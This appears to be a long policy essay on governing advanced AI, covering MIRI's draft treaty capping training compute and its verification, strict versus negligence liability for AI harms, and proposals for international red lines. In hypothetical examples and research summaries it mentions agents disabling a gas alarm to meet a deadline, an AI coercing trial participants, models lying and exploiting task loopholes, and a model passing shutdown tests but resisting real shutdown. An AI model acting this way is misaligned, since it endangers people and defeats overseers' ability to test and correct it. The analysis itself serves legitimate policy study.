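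Other rules on compute and chips can be confused with a cap. A reporting threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, requires developers to tell the government about large training runs but doesn't prohibit them. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a stricter version, a treaty that would subject developers above a compute threshold to audits and rigorous oversight but still let them train. A chip export control restricts who may buy advanced chips, but not what permitted buyers can train. A ban on superintelligence is defined by what the AI can do, regardless of how much compute it takes to build.

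The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported going ahead. The statement does not specify who would measure the agreement or the support, or how anyone would recognise superintelligence during development. A developer who wanted to comply would not know which training run to cancel, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

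*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that countries immediately pass laws and create institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from breaking down those rules, while scientists worked out how to build powerful AI that people can control. The early measures include banning AI systems that improve other AI systems and requiring licences for models above a certain size.

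ControlAI's outline does not explain why a government would accept the national rules before knowing that its rivals would. The plan also relies on regulators with some independence from politics, which would be hard to arrange in China. When Beijing tried to reduce air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their factories until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local governments might well protect a local AI company in the same way.

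### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) supplied most of the missing detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles, many adapted from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a model for that ability, the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

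| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, uses only techniques on an approved list, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
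| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The cap of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of Biden's reporting threshold, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the signatories scrap dozens of large warships they already had. Their own draft, by contrast, would let people keep using existing models. It would restrict further training of those models because anyone can download the weights of many of them.

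The draft measures hardware in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register the location, type and quantity of their chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Chip factories would also be monitored, and would have to stop making AI chips if nobody could track them.

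Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the operator's declared jobs. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

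An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a technical body would manage the inspections and adjust the thresholds. Other countries would join later. A country accused of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities of anyone trying to build superintelligence. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

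The consensus rule is a serious weakness because the council must approve each of these surprise inspections, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Both have the same veto over an IAEA-style agency that depends on the Security Council. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having each government gather its own intelligence and by letting any member act against a violator before the council reviews the action. Enforcement between the two leading powers would therefore rest on the threat of attacking each other's data centres. The precedents in the draft include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 airstrikes on its nuclear sites, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

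### How long it takes to reach the cap

An H100 can theoretically perform 989 trillion operations a second, or nearly 10¹⁵. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable figure for training. A thousand such chips reach the cap in about a month:

- 1,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- 10²⁴ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

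Doubling the number of chips halves the time. The table shows the same calculation for other clusters, along with Scher and colleagues' views on finding them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | About 500 years | Legal without monitoring |
| 100 | About 290 days | About 80 years | Finding clusters smaller than this may be quite difficult |
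| 1,000 | 29 days | About 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | About 3 days | About 290 days | Intelligence services can probably find it |
| 100,000 | About 7 hours | 29 days | Very hard to hide |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips could reach the cap in two years instead of five, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and better use of each chip. Either way, a secret run on an unmonitored cluster would take too long to be practical.

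The low cap limits the danger from the thousand-chip cluster. Governments might not find the cluster, and it could break the cap within a month, but a model just over the cap would be weaker than many that people already use. The same cluster would need about eight years to carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations, and during that time an employee could report it or an investigator could trace the chips.

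Everyone would know the location of a site with 100,000 chips, but the site could pass the cap in seven hours, well within the 24 hours a country has to admit inspectors. Because occasional visits would be too slow, the draft requires continuous on-site monitoring at declared clusters. Chips that could securely report their own use might eventually replace the resident inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions would take two to five years to develop.

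### Better algorithms under the same cap

All these times assume that training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that trend continued, after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as good as one that took 81 times as many operations at the start. Soon after that, a developer could legally train a model equivalent to one that had originally needed 10²⁶ operations.

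Negotiators could cut the cap by two-thirds each year to keep the capability of permitted models steady, but the limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of the usual trend.

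The draft treaty would restrict research on methods that make general AI models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited part. Researchers could still develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

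A halt lasting decades would depend more on this research ban than on the cap, because the cap alone would become a hundred times weaker in just over four years. The ban is also much harder to verify than the cap. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, following their employment and placing American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, which is a manageable number to track. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify, particularly when inspectors had to tell benign AI from dangerous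 AI.

The free-speech objection to licensing applies more strongly here, since the draft would stop people from publishing and teaching ideas. The American precedent for such a ban is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

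A newer difficulty is that existing models may be able to help build more advanced ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that AI did not seem clearly able to advance AI research very far, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once it could, governments would also have to control how people run finished models, which would require more intrusive inspections. Amodei's account of autumn 2026, in which developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI, suggests that AI has begun to reach this point. A treaty signed now would have to stop a data centre from running thousands of existing models as AI researchers while still letting it run them for other purposes. The draft permits monitoring of such use, but its numerical limits apply only to training.

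### How dangerous superintelligence would have to be

Restrictions this severe make sense only if superintelligence could well be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues start from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. Nobody can read a model's weights well enough to check what goals it has acquired in training. Developers still can't reliably stop models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. An alignment mistake in a superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

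The paper doesn't fully defend its claim that developers will fail to solve alignment in time, and relies partly on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents evidently put the risk below 10 per cent. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. These estimates are guesses, though often by people who know the technology well.

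Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller dangers. This is a persuasive reason to stop and look for a solution, but it doesn't establish how long the halt should last. They concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. But they want an agreement that could last for decades, because alignment may prove very hard and governments would also need time to prepare for mass unemployment and the misuse of AI.

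Some researchers at AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help, and that building stronger ones would bring back the danger. This is a good reason not to depend on automation, but a weaker argument against trying it with existing models during a halt.

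They also considered whether society could adapt by building defences, as it does against most dangerous technologies, but argued that attacks may come before the defences are ready. AI might eventually help to secure every critical computer system, for instance, but it could probably attack those systems before they were all secured. Biological weapons may be even harder to defend against.

A treaty that tracks chips and researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This answer assumes that someone would succeed in controlling it, whereas the main argument for the treaty is that nobody knows how. Their case is strongest for readers who think control could either succeed or fail. It would be stronger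 if the draft set firmer conditions for ending the halt. They suggest several, including years of success in solving alignment problems, but leave the details open to debate.

### Washington, Beijing and the case for stopping together

The draft assumes that the United States and China would both rather halt together than race. As with the AI companies, that preference depends on how much each side values winning. A government that expected superintelligence to bring military dominance would have a strong reason to sign the treaty and then cheat.

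Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expected leaders to act once they understood the danger, which is plausible but hard to test in advance. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

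Under such a treaty, the United States would give up its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues admit, and the free use of its far larger stock of computing power. China would have to accept limits on research into better chips while it was still building up its own chip industry. Stopping early would help negotiators because there would be fewer chips to find and probably no large secret data centres yet, but this advantage shrinks every year.

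In its *Summary* (May 2026), MIRI answered the objection about political will by pointing out that governments often refuse a policy until a crisis suddenly changes their minds. It did not expect them to adopt the whole agreement at once. The two governments might first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure. They could then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs before negotiating any limits. Their 2024 agreement restricting AI control over nuclear weapons is a small precedent. These early steps are more realistic than the full treaty, but none would slow AI development, so the two governments would still face the hardest bargaining.

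### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government appears to have proposed or endorsed a treaty like MIRI's by early December 2026. MIRI named none in its May summary, although a supportive government would have been its best answer to the doubts about political will. Speakers at the UN General Assembly in September expressed more concern about AI, but none reportedly called for a compute cap. According to the Future of Life Institute, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, a principle governments can support without limiting training runs. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

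Trump's position rules out the treaty for now, because the United States would hold one of the two founding seats on its council. China's main initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, aims to share AI more widely, which would be hard to combine with a freeze on making it more capable. The proposal for a compute cap is *still pending*, since no government seems to have formally accepted or rejected a draft.

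The Future of Life Institute responded to the September speeches by demanding measures that each country could take alone. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the calls for pacing but said the urgency required practical solutions. He asked every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to require licences before development and before release, make companies liable, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and bar unsafe companies from their markets. Four days later, after heads of state published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, the institute called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

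These demands avoid the long wait for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Countries that excluded unsafe companies could also put pressure on foreign developers that want to sell there. But the statement set no compute limit and did not define recursive self-improvement, which could mean anything from an engineer using AI to write training code to a model designing its successor unaided. A government that adopted the halt would have to decide what counted. If only the United States adopted it, MIRI's estimate implies that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months.

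## Strict liability for catastrophic harm

In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked every country to adopt measures including legal liability. Liability requires no treaty, inspectors or licensing office. A developer can release any model it chooses, but if the model injures people, a court can make the developer compensate them. The prospect of paying damages is meant to make developers careful beforehand.

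Tort law, which covers injuries that one party does to another outside a contract, already applies to AI companies. Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that it applies by default unless a statute overrides it, and no American statute exempts software in general. The dispute is over how much victims should have to prove, and whether any rule can make a developer care about harm far larger than its assets.

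### Four rules and one accident

Suppose a developer tests a model for months, hires outside experts to attack it and fixes every problem they find. A year after release, a chemical company is using the model as an agent to schedule maintenance. The agent switches off a gas alarm to finish a job on time, and a leak kills 200 people in a nearby town. The victims' families sue the developer.

To win a negligence claim, the families must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. The developer's test records are a strong defence, so the families will probably lose.

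Under strict liability, a developer is liable for the harm its model causes, however careful the developer was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains the rule in *Your AI Breaks It?* with the example of a neighbour's pet tiger. If the tiger bites off someone's hand, the neighbour has to pay, however good the cage was. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Anyone suing a developer would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

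Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. A manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, and the defect can be a mistake in making a particular item, a flaw in the design or the lack of a warning. Courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, so a factory pays when a defective bottle explodes, however careful it was. When they judge a design, they usually ask whether a safer one was reasonable, which is close to a negligence test. The families would argue that an agent able to disable a safety alarm without a person's approval has a defective design.

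Developers would have to buy insurance before releasing a model, so that there would be money to pay victims' families. The insurer would set the price according to how dangerous it thought the model was.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil made the best-known argument for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper starts from a standard idea in economics: a developer keeps the profits from releasing a risky model while strangers bear much of the danger, so it takes more risk than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

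A government could instead tax the risk, as some do carbon. But Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, pointed out that each ton of carbon dioxide adds a roughly known amount to climate change, whereas nobody can say how much danger a particular decision in an AI lab adds. With AI, though, it should often be easier to trace harm afterwards to one system and its developer.

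Developers also know their own models better than a regulator writing rules from outside, because they have the training data, the test results and the staff who built the system. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use that knowledge. Weil argued that only strict liability rewards the search for new safety methods, because a negligence court asks only whether the developer followed established ones. This is a serious advantage for AI, since nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe.

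Weil also objects that negligence is hard to prove. The families would have to name a reasonable step that would have prevented the leak. If no known test would have revealed that the agent might disable an alarm, there may be no such step. According to Weil's summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, courts do not accept "don't release the model" as a reasonable step.

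### Pricing a $10 trillion disaster

Strict liability would work well for the gas leak, because the developer could afford to compensate 200 families. It works badly for the largest risks. Suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm:

- Expected cost to society: $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion
- The most the developer can pay: $100 billion
- Expected bill for the developer: $100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million

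Removing this risk would be worth up to $1 billion, but the developer has a financial reason to spend only $10 million because it does not bear the cost of the other 99 per cent of the risk.

Insurance raises the amount available to victims, but not by nearly enough. Together, a $100 billion policy and the developer's own money would cover 2 per cent of the risk. Even $1 trillion in total would cover only 10 per cent.

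Weil's main answer is to make developers pay punitive damages for the risk of catastrophes that didn't happen. Courts add these damages to a victim's compensation, normally to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would add them when a smaller accident shows that a developer had been running a much larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Each of the 100 therefore receives another $20 million.

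That award equals the whole expected harm, so it would make the developer face the full risk only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen and reach a court. The less likely the accident, the larger the award has to be. In the $10 trillion example, punitive damages have to supply the missing $990 million:

| What the developer faces | Expected bill | Share of the risk priced |
|---|---|---|
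| Compensation from its own $100 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| The same, plus a $100 billion insurance policy | $20 million | 2% |
| Insurance that brings the total to $1 trillion | $100 million | 10% |
| Compensation from its own money, plus a 10% chance of a smaller accident and a $9.9 billion punitive award | $1 billion | 100% |
| The same with a 1% chance and a $99 billion award | $1 billion | 100% |
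| The same with a 0.1% chance and a $100 billion award, the most it can pay | $110 million | 11% |

Punitive damages can close the gap only if smaller accidents are reasonably likely to come first, a limit Weil accepts. In the discussion below his summary, he also accepted that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large ones any less likely. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

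A jury would have to judge that as well as the probability of an event that never happened. Weil replied that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and have to do so before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, though a regulator can revise a bad estimate more easily than a court can reopen a verdict.

American law would also have to change. Courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial the multiple is 200. Courts have also never based an award on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks state courts could make these changes but legislatures are more likely to.

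### Criminals, copies and insurers

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they still have to prove that its model caused the harm, which is harder when a criminal is involved. If a terrorist had released the gas after consulting the model, a textbook and two rival chatbots, the families would have to show that the attack would not have happened without this model's answers.

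In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) doubted that courts should always make the developer pay, even if they could. He imagined a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would blame the developer for that. Similarly, American courts generally do not hold gun sellers strictly liable, because the danger comes from improper use.

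Strict liability could be limited to models with abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, but Ramakrishnan argued that the boundary is hard to draw. Some models can attack critical infrastructure on their own, and others can only find flaws in complicated code. The important difference between them is how much risk each creates, and negligence law already weighs that risk against the reasons for releasing the model.

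He also objected that strict liability ignores benefits. If a medical chatbot's developer had to pay for every plausible but mistaken diagnosis, the developer would make the chatbot refuse more questions, even if it prevents more deaths than it causes. Weil would subsidise the benefits separately. But Ramakrishnan pointed out that a general subsidy does not change the developer's incentive to have the chatbot refuse a particular question. The objection is weaker for catastrophic harm, because a developer can make its model refuse to help design pathogens without making it much less useful to most people.

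Open models raise both problems because criminals and defenders can use them. Weil thought Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its Llama model to build a biological weapon. But if Chinese companies learned from Llama, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous model to stay ahead of them, nobody could sue Meta for the resulting harm. Weil concluded that open releases might need some direct regulation.

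Insurers would also have trouble pricing the risk. They normally set prices from records of many similar losses, which do not exist for AI catastrophes, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to list. Weil would let a developer without insurance release a model only if its investors put up enough money to cover the risk. This would give insurers and investors some of the power of a licensing authority, and Weil acknowledged that the arrangement is a hybrid of liability and advance regulation.

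An alternative is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits their liability. According to Weil, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggested that the Act might be a good model for AI. Weil objected that the public would then bear the cost of the worst outcomes, which are the ones developers most need to think about. A limit does make sense if the main aim is to pay victims quickly.

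Damages would be useless after an extreme catastrophe, because there might be no functioning court or nobody left to sue. Bankruptcy causes a similar problem at much lower levels of harm. Ramakrishnan compared two ways of releasing a model, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion under the safer release and $5 trillion under the riskier one, which is more profitable. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, which would save the company. Punitive damages could restore some of the incentive under strict liability, but only if a smaller accident occurred, in which case the riskier release would lead to a larger award.

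### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule. He rejected Weil's claim that negligence cannot reach the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model. In the court cases he found, AI developers defended themselves by saying they had taken reasonable precautions. None said that it could not have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour.

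He did want courts to allow claims for purely financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Negligence law rarely covers such harm, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent may have no claim. He also wanted courts to let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. In the gas leak, the families could then reach a jury without first finding an expert to explain what the developer did wrong, and the developer could still defend itself with its test records.

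These changes would remove much of the difficulty of proof Weil complained about, but they would not price the other 99 per cent of a $10 trillion risk, and Ramakrishnan does not claim they would. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he thought advance regulation was urgently needed because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging.

One of his reasons applies to every form of liability. A developer that looks for dangers creates documents that victims can use against it, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage the research that society most needs from AI companies. Chen and colleagues used an economic model to reach a compatible conclusion, that making companies pay more than the actual harm can help in ordinary cases, but rules that limit extreme risks can work better than liability for those risks.

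### What existing law already covers

Ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers. It is unclear whether product liability also applies, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against a chatbot company, but the parties settled it and four related cases in January 2026. Under a 2025 California statute, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

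Even if courts ruled that models are products, product liability would not cover every case. Ramakrishnan noted that it depends on a sale or commercial distribution, so it would not cover stolen weights, many open releases or models that a company uses internally. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 came from models that OpenAI was still testing. Negligence law can apply to such cases because it covers careless conduct of any kind.

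In October 2024, the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and professors, approved a project on principles of civil liability for AI. The principles could guide judges but would not bind them.

### Europe withdraws a fault-based directive

In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, instead kept fault as the basis for liability. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed a causal link unless the defendant disproved it. The families in the gas leak would have found it easier to connect the developer's carelessness to the deaths, but the developer would still have been liable only if it had been careless.

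The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. That May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, though some lawmakers and governments tried to save it, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025). The official notice followed on 6 October. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the stated reason was that no agreement was foreseeable. The directive therefore counts as *rejected*, although the Commission left open a revised proposal or another approach.

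The AI Liability Directive did not contain strict liability, so its failure is little evidence of how a strict liability proposal would fare. A companion proposal with a stricter standard, the revised Product Liability Directive, did pass. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes that the EU adopted it in October 2024. The revised directive makes producers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under its rules, the families would have to prove a defect but not carelessness.

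### The AI LEAD Act

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous product. Claimants would have to prove that the product caused their harm, though according to PolicyRisk, a court could infer a defect from some incidents.

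The sponsors were thinking mainly of children. Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. This focus gave the bill sympathetic victims and support from both parties, but the bill was not designed for catastrophes that would bankrupt a developer.

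The bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which the National Law Review thought might be unfair to defendants. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* judged the Trump administration unlikely to approve the bill, since the administration's AI Action Plan opposed theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, but the bill has no recorded committee vote.

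### Strict liability in Rhode Island, a shield in Illinois

After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained a liability clause, the most direct attempt at strict liability came from Rhode Island, where legislators introduced two bills in 2025. Weil endorsed them as "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in a press release from the state's General Assembly. Legislators tried again in February 2026 with H 8052.

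The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would make developers pay "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI system did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult had done it. A developer would escape liability if it proved that the system had met the standard expected of a person doing the same job. The bill therefore imposes strict liability on the developer but applies a negligence standard to the system's conduct. If an AI system switched off a gas alarm to save time, the victims' families would probably win, because a human planner who did the same would be negligent.

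They would lose if a terrorist had asked for the model's help, because the bill excludes harm that a user intended. It also excludes harm caused by the negligence of the user or anyone who modified the system. These exceptions meet many of Ramakrishnan's objections, but they mean the bill does not cover biological and cyber attacks by criminals, which are among the disasters that advocates of strict liability cite most often.

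The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) still opposed the bill, arguing that developers have little or no insight into or control over how other companies use their models. The exceptions already address part of that objection. On 26 March, the day of the coalition's letter, a House committee recommended holding the bill for further study, according to BillTrack50. A Senate committee had recommended the same for one of the earlier bills in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358*.

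The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, offered to states in July 2026, would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims could recover full damages from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and those companies could then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that published a model's weights would remain responsible for changes it should have known the release would allow.

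A court would still have to find the model defective. It would consider how well the model was tested and secured, and whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time. The last factor would help the families, since even a well-tested agent may act too quickly for anyone to intervene.

Other bills would reduce liability for developers that follow approved safety practices. This gives developers a predictable legal position and a reason to accept outside standards, but a protected company has less reason to look for dangers that the standard missed. The Future of Life Institute's text rules out this protection, because complying with a regulation or voluntary standard would not be enough to defeat a claim.

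SB 3444 in Illinois, which OpenAI supported, offered developers the most generous exchange. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* describes a shield against liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would publish a safety protocol and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, it could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Under the main route, no outsider would have to certify the model, so a careless developer that had published its protocol and reports could avoid damages it would owe under ordinary negligence.

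Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, and experts told Fortune in April that the shield was unlikely to pass. Illinois instead enacted a frontier safety law with mandatory audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's safe harbour lets developers comply by following substantially equivalent rules.

| Proposal | Standard | Latest known status, early December 2026 |
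|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Fault, with easier proof | Withdrawn in October 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability, partly strict | In the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Rhode Island S 358 (2025) | Strict, for harm to people not using the system | Held for further study |
| Rhode Island H 8052 (2026) | Strict, if a person acting the same way would be at fault | Held for further study |
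| Future of Life Institute model bill | Product liability, shared by developers, distributors and deployers | A text for states to introduce |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness only, for developers that qualify | Sent to a Senate panel in February 2026, not enacted |

Strict liability for AI catastrophes is *still pending*, because it has active sponsors and committees postponed a decision on the Rhode Island bills. Neither H 8052 nor the Future of Life Institute's text requires insurance or provides for punitive damages after a smaller accident. If passed, either one would make it easier for the families in the gas leak to win, but a developer with $100 billion would still face an expected liability of at most $10 million for the $10 trillion risk.

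## International red lines

A red line prohibits a use or behaviour of AI whatever the benefits, whereas strict liability lets a developer take a risk if it is prepared to pay for the damage. Supporters of red lines are concerned about harm that no court could put right, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

Red lines are absolute prohibitions, but people often confuse them with risk thresholds, which trigger safeguards. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company that reaches one may continue once its safeguards are good enough. If governments drew a red line against AI launching nuclear weapons, a developer could not win an exemption by testing its system thoroughly.

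The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known campaign for an international agreement, sometimes blurs the distinction between red lines and thresholds. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The campaign describes this promise as an early red line, but it is a threshold that triggers a conditional pause.

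### Uses and behaviours

An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, distinguishes bans on uses, which restrict people, from bans on behaviours, which restrict the AI system. A government could ban a use by forbidding the police to use AI for mass surveillance, even though the software would still be capable of it. A ban on behaviours could require, for example, that an AI system never copy itself, evade shutdown or help to make biological weapons, even when someone tells it to.

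An inspector enforcing a ban on a use of AI needs evidence that somebody broke it, such as a purchase contract, a network of cameras or a complaint from a victim. This evidence can be hard to get, especially from an army. A ban on an AI behaviour is harder still to verify, because the developer has to show beforehand that the system will never behave that way, including in situations nobody has tried.

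Testing can't show that a model will never cross a red line. If a model never tries to copy itself in 10,000 tests, its developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that customers run a million times a day could still make as many as 300 attempts a day. Even this estimate assumes that customers behave like the testers, whereas attackers deliberately search for instructions that make a model misbehave. A model might also recognise a shutdown test and comply with it, then resist a real shutdown later.

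*AI governance through global red lines* supports red lines but concedes that, for many current language models, developers could not show compliance ("probably they cannot"). One reason is that nobody can trace in enough detail why a model produces a particular answer. Another is that models learn by imitating people, which doesn't make them safe, so a better analysis would probably show that they do cross the line.

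Under the article's proposal, regulators would decide how much safety the public needs, as they do for nuclear plants, and developers would have to work out how to provide it. This is consistent, but far more demanding than it looks. If developers can't prove their models are safe enough, a government that enforced the rule would have to keep most frontier models off the market, and a short list of prohibitions would become a moratorium in practice.

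### From autonomous weapons to the Global Call

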